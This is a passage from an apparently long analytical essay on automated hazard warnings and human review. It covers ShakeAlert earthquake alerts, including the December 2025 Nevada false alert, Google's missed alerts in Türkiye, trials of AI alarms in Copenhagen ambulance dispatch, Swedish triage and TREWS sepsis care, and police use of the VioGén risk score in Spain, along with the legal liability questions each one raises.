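If a company has the best forecast and the official service has not issued a warning, the company generally has no duty to tell anyone, because American law does not usually require strangers to rescue each other. Even a weather broadcaster owes the public little. In *Brandt v. The Weather Channel* (1999), a federal court in Florida dismissed a claim over a man lost at sea after he relied on the channel's forecast, reasoning that a broadcaster has no duty to warn its viewers at large. Contracts can create a duty to paying customers, and a company may also acquire one if it undertakes to warn a particular town and leads the town to rely on it.

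Japanese law, by contrast, restricts who can receive private forecasts. Since a reform in 2023, companies can get a permit to forecast floods and landslides with newer methods, but they must explain the forecasts' limits to their customers and take steps to stop the forecasts reaching anyone else. The rule prevents rival warnings. However, if the agency misses a flood that a company correctly forecast, the law will have kept that forecast from most of the people in the flood's path.

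India imposes up to a year in prison on anyone who circulates a "false alarm or warning" that leads to panic. The section does not say that the person must know the alarm is false, though the Act's offence of making a false claim for relief does say this. A company would have to argue that a reasonable forecast isn't false just because the storm turned away. The good-faith protection also covers companies working on behalf of the government, so such a company has a strong reason to send its forecast only to officials.

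Google already warns the public directly about earthquakes in many countries, so nothing technical stops a company from doing the same for floods. The stronger objection is that the company does not know which roads are open or where the shelters are, and will not be there afterwards to answer for a needless evacuation. SAPEA's review suggests that European governments clarify legal responsibilities in work shared between public and private bodies, and flood warnings are a good place to start.

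A narrower duty would avoid most of the objections. It would require a company that publishes or sells forecasts of dangerous floods to tell the national service when its model predicts one that the service has not warned about. This would cost the company very little and keep the service as the only official source of warnings. It would also let others examine any delay, because the service would have a timestamped recommendation and would have to say what it did next.

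## Earthquake alerts sent without human approval

Earthquake alerts reach people's phones without human approval because the shaking from a typical earthquake would be over before anyone could finish a ten-minute check. A forecaster can spend that long checking a flood signal and still leave residents time to move.

Earthquake early warning systems detect an earthquake that has already begun and send a message that travels faster than the shaking. A breaking fault first sends out P-waves, which travel through rock at roughly 6 kilometres per second and shake the ground weakly. The S-waves behind them travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second and do far more damage. Mexico, Japan, Taiwan and several other countries run such systems, according to WTOP News' *What to know about earthquake early warning systems* (2026).

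### Seven seconds from fault to phone

The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert for California, Oregon and Washington. Its software reports an earthquake after detecting P-waves at four or more stations. Where stations are dense, the first alert usually goes out four to six seconds after the fault starts to slip, according to *ShakeAlert Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025). Many phones receive the alert half a second to five seconds later.

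Suppose the system takes five seconds to publish an alert and two to deliver it, so that phones sound seven seconds after the earthquake starts. For someone *D* kilometres away, the S-waves arrive after *D*/3.5 seconds, so the warning in seconds is

$$\frac{D}{3.5}-7$$

| Distance | S-waves arrive after | Warning from an automatic alert | Warning if a person checks for ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
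| 20 km | 5.7 s | none | none |
| 40 km | 11.4 s | 4.4 s | none |
| 60 km | 17.1 s | 10.1 s | almost none |
| 100 km | 28.6 s | 21.6 s | 11.6 s |
| 150 km | 42.9 s | 35.9 s | 25.9 s |

People need between 5 and 15 seconds to drop to the floor, get under something solid and hold on. The automatic alert gives at least five seconds to anyone more than 42 kilometres away. A ten-second check increases that distance to 77 kilometres, and a one-minute check leaves no warning for anyone within about 235 kilometres, which is farther than dangerous shaking reaches in all but the largest earthquakes. In the earlier formula for when a review is worth its delay, the period for useful action would last only seconds.

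A large earthquake keeps growing as the break runs along the fault, so in some places the worst shaking comes well after the first S-waves. For the magnitude 7.0 earthquake off Cape Mendocino, California, in December 2024, Lux, Saunders and colleagues (2026), in *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance*, calculated maximum warning times of 5 to 55 seconds before potentially damaging shaking. But people closest to the fault, where the ground usually shakes hardest, often get no warning.

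### Who decided which earthquakes count

The software compares estimates of an earthquake's magnitude (its size) and intensity (how hard the ground shakes at a particular place) with fixed limits. American agencies measure intensity on the Modified Mercalli scale, on which 3 is weak shaking and 6 is strong. Japan has its own scale, which runs from 0 to 7.

| Alert | Earthquake must reach | Who receives it |
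|---|---|---|
| US Wireless Emergency Alerts | Magnitude 5.0 | Areas expecting intensity 4 or more |
| MyShake, California's phone app | Magnitude 4.5 | Areas expecting intensity 3 or more |
| Android silent notice, US west coast | Magnitude 4.5 | Areas expecting intensity 3 or more |
| Android loud alarm, US west coast | Magnitude 4.5 | Areas expecting intensity 5 or more |
| Japan's public warning | Expected intensity of at least "5 lower" somewhere, on the Japanese scale | Districts expecting 4 or more on the same scale |

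USGS and the emergency agencies of the three states set the American minimums, and the companies and agencies that deliver the alerts may choose stricter ones. USGS has the legal authority to do this because federal law makes it responsible for earthquake notifications and the Federal Emergency Management Agency has authorised it to use the national phone alert system, as *Revised Technical Implementation Plan for the ShakeAlert System* (Given, Allen and colleagues, 2018) explains. In Japan the Meteorological Agency sets the limits, and since 2007 the law has required it to issue earthquake early warnings.

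Automatic earthquake alerts are pre-authorised. The officials who set the alert thresholds accepted many needless alarms in advance, because early estimates are poor and waiting for better ones uses up the warning time. USGS advised operators to alert people at a lower expected intensity than the one they want to protect them from. In tests, people facing strong shaking got much less warning when the threshold was an expected intensity of 5 than when it was 4.

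Many people receive alarms for earthquakes they barely feel. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, in northern California, set off alerts on phones in Reno, Nevada, more than 180 miles away. Christie Rowe, who directs the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said that the first estimate had overstated the magnitude, and that she preferred an alert followed by mild shaking to a system that misses earthquakes that matter (Palma 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). McGuire and colleagues think operators could avoid many such alerts by raising the minimum magnitude for alerts to about 5.5, with little loss of warning in large earthquakes.

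ShakeAlert also checks its first estimate automatically. For the first five seconds, no alert goes farther than 100 kilometres from the epicentre, and after that the software sends alerts to its full range based on the latest estimate. In May 2023 its first magnitude estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was 6.4. Five seconds later the estimate was 5.5, and phones in Sacramento received no alert. The wait uses up five of the more than 20 seconds of warning that people beyond 100 kilometres would have, but doesn't delay alerts near the fault. A human reviewer could not work that quickly, but the principle of checking longest where waiting does the least harm also applies to slower hazards.

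ShakeAlert's first estimates tend to be too high, which gives people near the epicentre more warning. McGuire and colleagues write that the project has "implicitly accepted" these overestimates within the pause radius, and that ideally the extra alerts there would be a deliberate policy. If the overestimates ever cause harm, USGS will find it easier to defend a policy that someone formally approved.

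### A false alarm in Nevada

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists the first message at 8:07:09 a.m., but the agency's announcement gave the time as 8:06. People as far away as San Francisco received the alert, with instructions to take cover.

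USGS employs people to watch the system around the clock. In Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), Jeff McGuire, ShakeAlert's chief scientist, said these staff checked the data when the alert went out and found that the alert was false. According to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025), the agency had deleted the event by 8:20, at most 13 minutes after the first message. Although that was a quick correction, an approval step would need to be much faster.

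USGS took 40 days to publish its preliminary findings. Its *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traced the alert to five stations near the state border. Three produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had a broken seismometer, and the fifth, in a town, picked up local noise. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they "proved insufficient".

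The requirement for four stations protects the public only if stations fail independently. If each station has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, four independent stations would all do so once in a trillion moments. But if three of them share a communications link that fails just as often, a broken link and a false signal from the fourth station are enough, and the chance rises to one in a million. These figures are invented, and the real software also compares the timing and strength of the signals, but a rule that counted independent links as well as stations would probably be safer.

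USGS temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations. In January 2026 it was still working on changes to how the software recognises false triggers. That March its automatic detection system reported several more earthquakes that had not happened, of magnitude 3.2 to 3.8, but no phones sounded, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). All of these were too small to trigger phone alerts, so the lack of alerts does not show whether the new filters work.

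Within a week, five members of Congress from California wrote to the director of USGS to ask what had failed and which safeguards existed (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). Graff (2025) reported in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* that Governor Gavin Newsom connected the error with federal cuts, and that the Department of the Interior called this "deeply irresponsible". The technical explanation does not mention staffing, so Newsom's claim remains unproven.

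Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told The Washington Times (2025) that "Nobody dropped the ball". He was right about that morning, since no one on duty could have stopped the message. But people had connected the stations, written the filter and chosen the number four. Lux, a project scientist at the Berkeley Seismology Lab, told Graff that the system should have discarded the bad data. Her later paper on Cape Mendocino says the 2024 earthquake had already raised awareness of problems with "spurious triggers". Those triggers may have been different, but an inspector would want to know what the project did about them in the year before the Nevada alert.

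It was the first completely false alert among more than 170 sent since 2019. Human approval has not prevented false alarms elsewhere. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send phones a correction.

### The alerts that did not come in Türkiye

Android phones can detect earthquakes with their motion sensors. When many phones in one area shake at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's location and size and alert other phones nearby. The service matters most in countries with no public warning system. In June 2026, for example, it warned some Venezuelans before shaking reached them from two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5.

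The service was running in Türkiye on 6 February 2023, when a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the southeast at 4:17 a.m. and another of magnitude 7.5 followed about nine hours later. More than 50,000 people died in Türkiye alone. The country had early warning around Istanbul, mainly to protect infrastructure, but no official public alert for the southeast.

In July 2025, Google's researchers published an account in *Science* of what had happened. The software estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9 and sent 469 "Take Action" warnings, its loudest alerts, which override a phone's silent mode. Google told the BBC that about half a million people received the quieter "Be Aware" notice, which few sleeping people would have heard. For the second earthquake, the system sent 8,158 loud alerts and nearly four million quiet ones.

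After improving the software, the researchers reran it on the data from the first earthquake, and it produced 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. The loud alerts would have reached people up to about 158 kilometres from the epicentre with as much as 35 seconds of warning, close to the 38 seconds that the simple formula gives at that distance. The new version benefited from hindsight, as did the flood model that researchers replayed on the Valencia storm. The rerun therefore shows that the phones had collected enough data, but not how the software would perform in the next large earthquake. Not every alert would have saved someone, because 35 seconds is too short to get down from an eighth floor, though it is long enough to leave a ground-floor flat.

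In March 2011 Japan's system warned the northeast within seconds of detecting the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, but its magnitude estimate stayed too low, and the Japan Meteorological Agency did not warn the Tokyo area, where the shaking also became strong. The agency later added a method that predicts shaking from what nearby instruments are recording, without first estimating the earthquake's size. The system has also issued false alarms, including one in August 2013, when noise from a seafloor instrument made a magnitude 2.3 tremor look like a 7.8. Trains stopped, and the agency apologised.

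The public learned of the American false alert much sooner than the Turkish missed alerts. Everyone whose phone sounded on 4 December could tell within minutes that the ground was not shaking, and USGS published its preliminary findings 40 days later. People in southeastern Türkiye who were asleep when the earthquake struck had no way of knowing that their phones should have woken them. Google first told the BBC that its system "performed well", then published the figures 29 months after the earthquake. Missed alerts do far more harm than false ones, but they attract less scrutiny unless the operator has to report them.

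### From the duty officer to the people who set the limits

In Valencia the judge is investigating the minister who had to approve the alert. When an alert is automatic, an investigator has to examine earlier decisions that several bodies made over several years.

| Task | Who does it for ShakeAlert | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Set the minimum limits | USGS and three state emergency agencies | Too many alerts, or alerts that come too late |
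| Choose a limit above the minimum | MyShake, Google and other operators | One phone sounds and another stays silent in the same street |
| Test each software version | USGS and its university partners | The software underestimates a large earthquake |
| Maintain the stations and links | Regional seismic networks, including Nevada's | Faulty data, as in December 2025 |
| Pay for all of it | Congress and the states | Gaps in the network |

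ShakeAlert had missed 12 earthquakes by September 2023, partly because they were offshore or at the edge of the sensor network, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (2025). Japan has reduced that problem by laying sensors on the seabed.

American law protects the people who set the limits better than it would protect a duty officer who made a mistake in a crisis. The discretionary function exception covers policy judgements such as weighing speed against false alarms. Poor maintenance is harder to defend. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the Coast Guard allegedly let a lighthouse go dark. The Supreme Court held that once the government had chosen to run the light and sailors relied on it, the government had to take care to keep the light working. Someone injured because a technician skipped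 a required test on a new station could cite that case. The government would cite the bar on claims about misinformation and *Brown*, in which fishermen's families lost a case over a broken weather buoy.

USGS also states on its alert summaries that neither it nor the government is liable for damage from use of the information. This disclaimer may not bind someone who never saw it, so the statutory protections matter more. A separate federal law protects phone companies that take part in the national alert system from liability for sending an alert or failing to send one.

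Organisations that connect machinery to the alerts decide for themselves which alerts will trigger it. Metrolink, the commuter railway around Los Angeles, has linked ShakeAlert to its train control system, and Mass Transit's *Metrolink to deploy Earthquake Early Warning System during worldwide earthquake drill* reports that an earthquake in April 2025 halted three trains. If a train braked for an earthquake that never happened and a passenger fell, the passenger would probably make a claim against the railway, because it chose which alerts would apply the brakes.

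These protections do not remove the duty to explain, which suits automatic alerts well because the evidence survives. The limits are written down, messages are timestamped to a fraction of a second, and investigators can run the same software on the same data. USGS publishes a summary after each alert. A public body could reasonably require the same from any company that warns its residents, including a count of the people who should have received an alert and did not.

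### Could floods and wildfires work the same way?

Earthquake alerts can acceptably be sent without human approval because a false alert does little harm, approval would take longer than the warning lasts, and the operator can count its mistakes.

Given and colleagues cite a study of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake on the Hayward Fault, near San Francisco, in which taking cover after an alert could prevent 1,500 injuries, a benefit worth about $300 million. If a false alert made four million people spend 15 seconds under a table, it would take up about 16,700 hours, worth $500,000 at $30 an hour. The benefit of one useful alert would therefore equal the cost of 600 such false alerts. The estimate leaves out fright, falls, stopped trains and people who switch off their alerts, so the true number is lower, but sending the alert could still be justified even if it were much lower.

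Seismologists can also tell within minutes whether an earthquake happened and how strong it was, so they can test a new alert threshold against past earthquakes before using it. Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom did this with 143 earthquakes to look for the thresholds that best balanced missed alerts against needless ones.

| | Earthquake | Flood | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting on a false alert | Seconds under a table | Low for going upstairs, high for evacuating a town | Low for packing a bag, high for evacuating a town |
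| Time available for a check | None | Minutes in a flash flood, days on a large river | Minutes to hours |
| Can the operator count its errors? | Yes, over hundreds of events | Yes, but one river seldom floods | Only partly, because crews may stop the fire |

Some flood warnings share more of these features than evacuation orders do. In Valencia the useful message was to climb to an upper floor and keep out of garages, which barely inconveniences a household if the ravine stays within its banks. An agency could send that message automatically when a gauge passes a set level, and leave the decision to evacuate a town to an official. Floods, unlike earthquakes, usually leave enough time for someone to check first, so the reason to automate would be that nobody may be available to do it. In Kerr County the officials who could have checked the river gauge were ill, away or asleep.

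An automatic flood message also needs more than one gauge that works during the flood, because a branch caught on a single sensor would otherwise send a false alert to a whole valley. Nevada's three stations are a reason to give the second gauge its own power and connection. Agencies would have to test the water level that triggers the message against decades of readings. If a small stream had only one serious flood in that time, the test would show how often the message is sent needlessly but very little about how often it fails to warn of a flood.

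Automatic alerts suit wildfires less well than earthquakes. The front moves with the wind, satellite maps may be 45 minutes apart, and the safe direction depends on which roads are open. Telling everyone to leave at once can fill the roads that the people in most danger need. Past alerts are also hard to learn from, because if firefighters stop the flames at a ridge, nobody can be sure whether the town below needed to leave. A county could still automate a lower-risk step, the "get ready" warning to neighbouring zones, which west Altadena never received.

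## Trials of AI alarms in emergency calls and sepsis care

Ambulance dispatchers and hospital doctors can ignore AI alarms, whereas an automatic earthquake alert goes out whether or not a seismologist agrees with it. Researchers have recorded how staff responded to thousands of these alarms, so they can measure under-response. Inquiries into floods and fires have had to infer it from a single event.

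### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops outside hospital, the dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's description, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests at Copenhagen's emergency medical service, which covers 1.8 million people.

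The software analysed the speech in each call and estimated the probability of a cardiac arrest once a second. When the estimate passed a set threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. An alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen in one group, while in the other the software logged the alert without showing it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, had instructions to send an ambulance and a doctor at once if they accepted an alert. They were free to ignore alerts, and the system logged the ones they ignored.

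Over 16 months the service received 226,130 calls. The software processed only 169,049 of them because its server was too small. It flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 entered the trial. The researchers then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started chest compressions. That left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
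|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to the software's alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time to the dispatcher's recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

Chance could explain all of these differences. But the software on its own flagged 85.0 percent of the 1,110 arrests across all the calls it processed, while dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent.

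The trial's design explains part of the gap. It could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of those without help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition would have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10 points the trial was designed to detect. It actually rose by 2.6 points, and a simple calculation of the margin of error gives a range from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial is therefore good evidence that dispatchers did not follow the software closely, but weaker evidence that the alerts had no effect.

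Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared for those who did not see it. The alert hardly shortened decision time, and the dispatchers who saw it seem to have kept questioning the caller until they reached their own conclusion.

If dispatchers had followed every alert they saw, they would have recognised 22 more cardiac arrests, and the rest about 20 seconds sooner. Blomberg and colleagues report 54 additional arrests, but that total includes 32 that dispatchers missed while the alert was hidden from them. Following the alerts would also have meant sending full emergency responses to 1,519 more false alarms, about 28 for each of the 54 additional arrests, and would have increased the number of ambulances sent by 2.7 percent.

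These figures can go into the earlier formula for when a review is worth its delay. About 17.8 percent of alerts were right (*p*). Dispatchers held back the full response from 35.5 percent of the false ones (*r*), failed to recognise 6.9 percent of the real arrests (*m*) and took 20 seconds (*d*). Suppose that recognising an arrest stops being useful after ten minutes (*T*). The dispatchers' check was then worth making only if the benefit of a prompt response to a real arrest was less than the burden of about 16 needless responses. Few people would value it so low, though a city short of ambulances would have to include the harm to other patients who wait longer. Some of the 22 patients may also have got an ambulance for another reason, in which case the check did less harm than this calculation assumes.

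### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies, only two of which were randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial, and the other ran in two Swedish regions from 2021 to 2024. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the Swedish trial.

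The Swedish trial covered moments when more low-priority patients were waiting than there were ambulances. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients, and the software scored each one's risk from the nurse's notes and the answers to a standard questionnaire. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, it marked the patient with the highest risk, and in the rest it showed nothing. The dispatcher consulted the nurses who had taken the calls before sending the ambulance. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first free ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst.

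| | Mark shown | Mark hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 660 | 585 |
| Correct choice | 68.3% | 62.5% |
| Ambulance went first to the software's choice | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance | 96 seconds | 202 seconds |

Choosing at random would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time, so neither group did very well. But here dispatchers usually followed the software, and they took about half as long to decide. If they had always followed it, 72.2 percent of the choices would have been correct, so on average their overrides made the result slightly worse.

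The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. Red marks were right in 78.5 percent of cases and orange ones in 67.4 percent. Dispatchers could have used the color to overrule the weaker recommendations more often, but they followed both kinds at similar rates, 81.7 percent for red and 80.3 percent for orange.

The evidence is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 decisions instead of the planned 1,500 because one of the researchers needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the main result is statistically significant. They had not planned the comparison of decision times. They discarded 350 comparisons that dispatchers had repeated before any ambulance left, 200 of which had begun in the group without a mark. Some dispatchers may have pressed the button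 again hoping to get a recommendation. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

Still, the difference in behaviour is large, and the nature of the two tasks may explain it. In Sweden, the dispatcher had asked for the mark, and an ambulance was about to leave and had to go to somebody, so following the mark required nothing extra. In Copenhagen, the alert arrived unrequested in the middle of a conversation, and following it usually meant sending vehicles that the patient did not need. People can also accept software too readily, as Spanish police have done with VioGén, which scores the risk to victims of domestic violence.

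Most research on newer AI has taken place outside the control room. Of the 18 studies Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 developed models on old records, and none of those 11 tested its model on data from elsewhere. One team gave GPT-4o Mini, a language model from OpenAI, scenarios in which it had to choose the most urgent ambulance request. It agreed with paramedics 76.5 percent of the time overall, and 93.8 percent of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. It therefore agreed less often when paramedics disagreed with one another, which is when a dispatcher would most want advice. The review concludes that AI is still far from routine use in emergency dispatch.

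### What three hours meant in the TREWS study

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and doctors try to give antibiotics early. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, scans hospital records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other senior clinician can open it, see the analysis, and approve or reject the proposed diagnosis by recording whether they think the patient has sepsis.

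The main study, published by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covered 6,877 sepsis patients whom the software had flagged in five hospitals. A later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That is a relative reduction of 18.7 percent, after adjustment for differences between patients. These figures imply that about 14 percent of the promptly confirmed patients died, against about 18 percent of the others, who include patients whose alert a clinician dismissed, never assessed or confirmed late.

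Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) reported that patients were 20 percent less likely to die "because" of the system. The study could not show this because it did not randomly assign patients to quick or slow doctors, so the two groups may have differed before anyone opened an alert.

An invented example shows how this could produce the whole result. Suppose speed makes no difference, and 30 percent of patients with complicated illnesses die, compared with 10 percent of other patients. If complicated cases make up 20 percent of the promptly confirmed group and 40 percent of the other group, 14 percent of the first group die and 18 percent of the second.

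There is evidence that the groups differed in this way. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021), a study of the same system, found that clinicians more often dismissed correct alerts for patients who were severely ill in other ways or lacked the typical symptoms. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who wait longer for a response may have a smaller or overwhelmed care team. Such a team could also do worse at the rest of the patients' care.

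Adams and colleagues adjusted for what the records contained, so any remaining imbalance would have to come from things the records miss, such as how busy the ward was that hour. A simple comparison could also understate the benefit of speed, if doctors hurry most for the patients who look closest to death. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rated the Adams study at serious risk of bias because prompt responses are not random.

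### Randomised sepsis alarms

Taj and colleagues found nine studies of AI advice in live use in general medicine, six of them randomised. In one trial, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients with sepsis to standard care or to care with an AI warning that also automatically notified a pharmacist. Patients with the warning received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports a Thai trial that randomised groups of patients, in which 68 percent of patients in the alarm group got antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 percent of those given standard care.

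Alarms can make treatment faster, which the TREWS study could only suggest. It is less certain that alarms save lives. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those four were not randomised.

Some of the better results came from systems that sent alarms to someone other than the dispatcher or ward doctor. The pharmacist was one example. Another was a group of nurses who worked remotely for 19 American hospitals and reviewed risk scores that software updated every hour. The risk of death within 30 days of an alarm was 16 percent lower in those hospitals than in hospitals still waiting for the system. This comparison was not randomised either, but nurses assigned to review alarms do not have to interrupt other work to do it, as dispatchers and ward doctors do.

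### Why correct alarms wait

Three alarm systems got very different responses from staff.

| | Copenhagen software | TREWS | Epic Sepsis Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases it flagged | 85% | 82% | 33% |
| Alerts that were right | 18% | 38%, in the clinicians' own judgement | 12% |
| What staff did | Recognised arrests no faster | Assessed 89% of alerts | Acknowledged 13% at one health system |

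Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, makes the Epic Sepsis Model. The model's accuracy figures and response rate come from different hospitals, so they don't describe one workplace. Henry and colleagues reported the high response to TREWS. A senior member of their team, Suchi Saria, is also affiliated with Bayesian Health, which sells software like TREWS.

Most alarms for a rare event will be false even if the software is good. Six or seven of every 1,000 Copenhagen calls concerned a cardiac arrest. The software caught most of them but also wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the other calls, or about 26. Halving that error rate would still leave seven in ten alerts false.

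False alarms probably don't fully explain why clinicians ignore alerts, since they confirmed only 38 percent of the TREWS alerts they assessed and still kept assessing them. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic model's measured performance fell from 87 percent to 53 percent when it could use only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of its apparent skill came from the doctor's own suspicion. An alarm that repeats what the doctor already thinks is easy to ignore, and ignoring it may do little harm.

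**Workload.** Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to assess a TREWS alert within three hours if there had been many alerts in the previous day. They suggest that busy staff may see dismissing an alert as quicker than assessing the patient and completing the form. If so, the design of the screen encouraged under-response. But emergency department staff, who are also busy, were 22 percent more likely than others to respond in time. They know less about each patient, so they have more reason to look, and they see the alerts more often. Clinicians who had recently used the system were also 22 percent more likely to respond.

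The Copenhagen software gave dispatchers no explanation for its alarms, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes. TREWS showed the findings behind its alert. It replaced a pop-up that, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, appeared whenever a patient met a fixed list of criteria. Staff responded better to TREWS, but the explanations may not be the reason, because the systems also differed in accuracy, training and the time staff had to react. None of these studies tested the same alarm with and without an explanation. The Swedish dispatchers were indifferent to the red and orange marks, which suggests that more information on the screen does not guarantee a better decision.

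A harder problem is that clinicians tend to reject an alarm when it contradicts their own impression, which is when a correct alarm is most useful. Clinicians assessed 2,463 alerts within three hours for patients with sepsis who went on to receive antibiotics for at least four days, or until they died or moved to another hospital. They dismissed 712 of these alerts (29 percent). Some of the patients may not yet have had sepsis when the doctor looked, so this figure may overstate how often clinicians were wrong.

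### Who could answer for an ignored alarm

Blomberg and colleagues reported no claim or complaint against a dispatcher. Their protocol allowed dispatchers to ignore an alert, which would have protected any who did. In the 32 missed arrests where the alert was hidden, the dispatcher could not be at fault for ignoring it. The researchers had deliberately withheld these correct alarms, and they could justify this only because nobody yet knew whether showing them would help.

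Outside a research trial, a family could blame the dispatcher, the ambulance service or the firm that supplied the software. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an English case that did not involve AI, the London Ambulance Service accepted a call but took 40 minutes to reach a woman with severe asthma. The Court of Appeal held the service liable because it had no good reason for the delay. As in *DeLong*, the American case about a burglary call, the service had promised help to one particular person.

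The family could point to the time of an ignored alert, but the service could reply that a careful dispatcher who knew that four in five alerts were false might well have asked another question first. In Denmark the argument would probably differ, because injured patients usually claim from a public scheme whose test is whether an experienced specialist would have acted differently, and they need not prove fault. There the log would help show what could have been done, and the family could be paid without first winning a lawsuit against the dispatcher.

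In a hospital the family would also have to prove that the delay killed the patient. If speed caused the whole difference in the TREWS study, the 18.7 percent relative reduction in deaths would mean that prompt confirmation could have saved about 19 of every 100 patients who died in the slower group. Civil courts usually ask whether the delay more likely than not caused the death, so a family with only this statistic would lose, even though the delays together would have killed many people. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but English courts have refused to do so in cases like this.

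It makes more sense to hold the hospital responsible than the doctor, because the hospital can see from its own log that staff dismiss more correct alerts at night, and it controls the rota, the alert threshold and the form that makes confirming slower than dismissing. If it reads the log and changes none of these, it has made a decision of its own. The developer has a good defence when its alarm was right, though a claimant could argue that the product had raised so many false alarms that staff learned to ignore it.

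EU law treats software that ranks emergency calls as high-risk. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and that services document the AI's output, any override and the outcome, so that others can audit them. These records can mislead unless they include the alerts that nobody opened. In the TREWS hospitals, 27 percent of alerts had no assessment after three hours. A doctor who dismisses an alert leaves a signed judgement that a lawyer can quote, so a hospital that disciplines people for wrong dismissals would give its staff a reason to leave alerts unopened, which may leave no record of a judgement.

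## VioGén: police confirmation of computed risk scores in Spain

When a woman in Spain reports violence by her partner or former partner, software called VioGén computes her risk of another attack. Police officers leave the result unchanged about 95 percent of the time, and it determines how much police protection she gets. Spanish officers appear to defer to the software more than Copenhagen's dispatchers, who gained almost no time from correct alarms partly because they kept making their own decisions.

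Police have used VioGén since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 they had made more than seven million assessments with it. The software is simpler than most AI. According to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry's current protocol for police, it does not learn from its results and its cut-off points stay fixed. An officer using it still faces the same choice as someone reviewing an AI recommendation.

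### From an interview to a risk level

An officer interviews the woman, then fills in a form with 35 indicators, such as whether threats have escalated in the past six months and whether she has told the man she wants to leave. The officer should also look for witnesses, documents and the man's criminal record, and is not allowed to hand the form to the woman. The software gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into a risk level.

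*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, gives the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form, on which totals ran from 0 to about 68. A total between 9.4 and 21.9 meant low risk, and anything above 45.3 meant extreme risk. The developers wanted few dangerous cases to fall below the lowest cut-off and most grave cases to land in the upper levels. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them, so an officer who accepted a low rating was also accepting the ministry's estimate of how much protection Spain could supply.

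| Risk level | Share of active cases, 2021 | Next routine assessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 0.02% | 72 hours |
| High | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Medium | 12.02% | 30 days |
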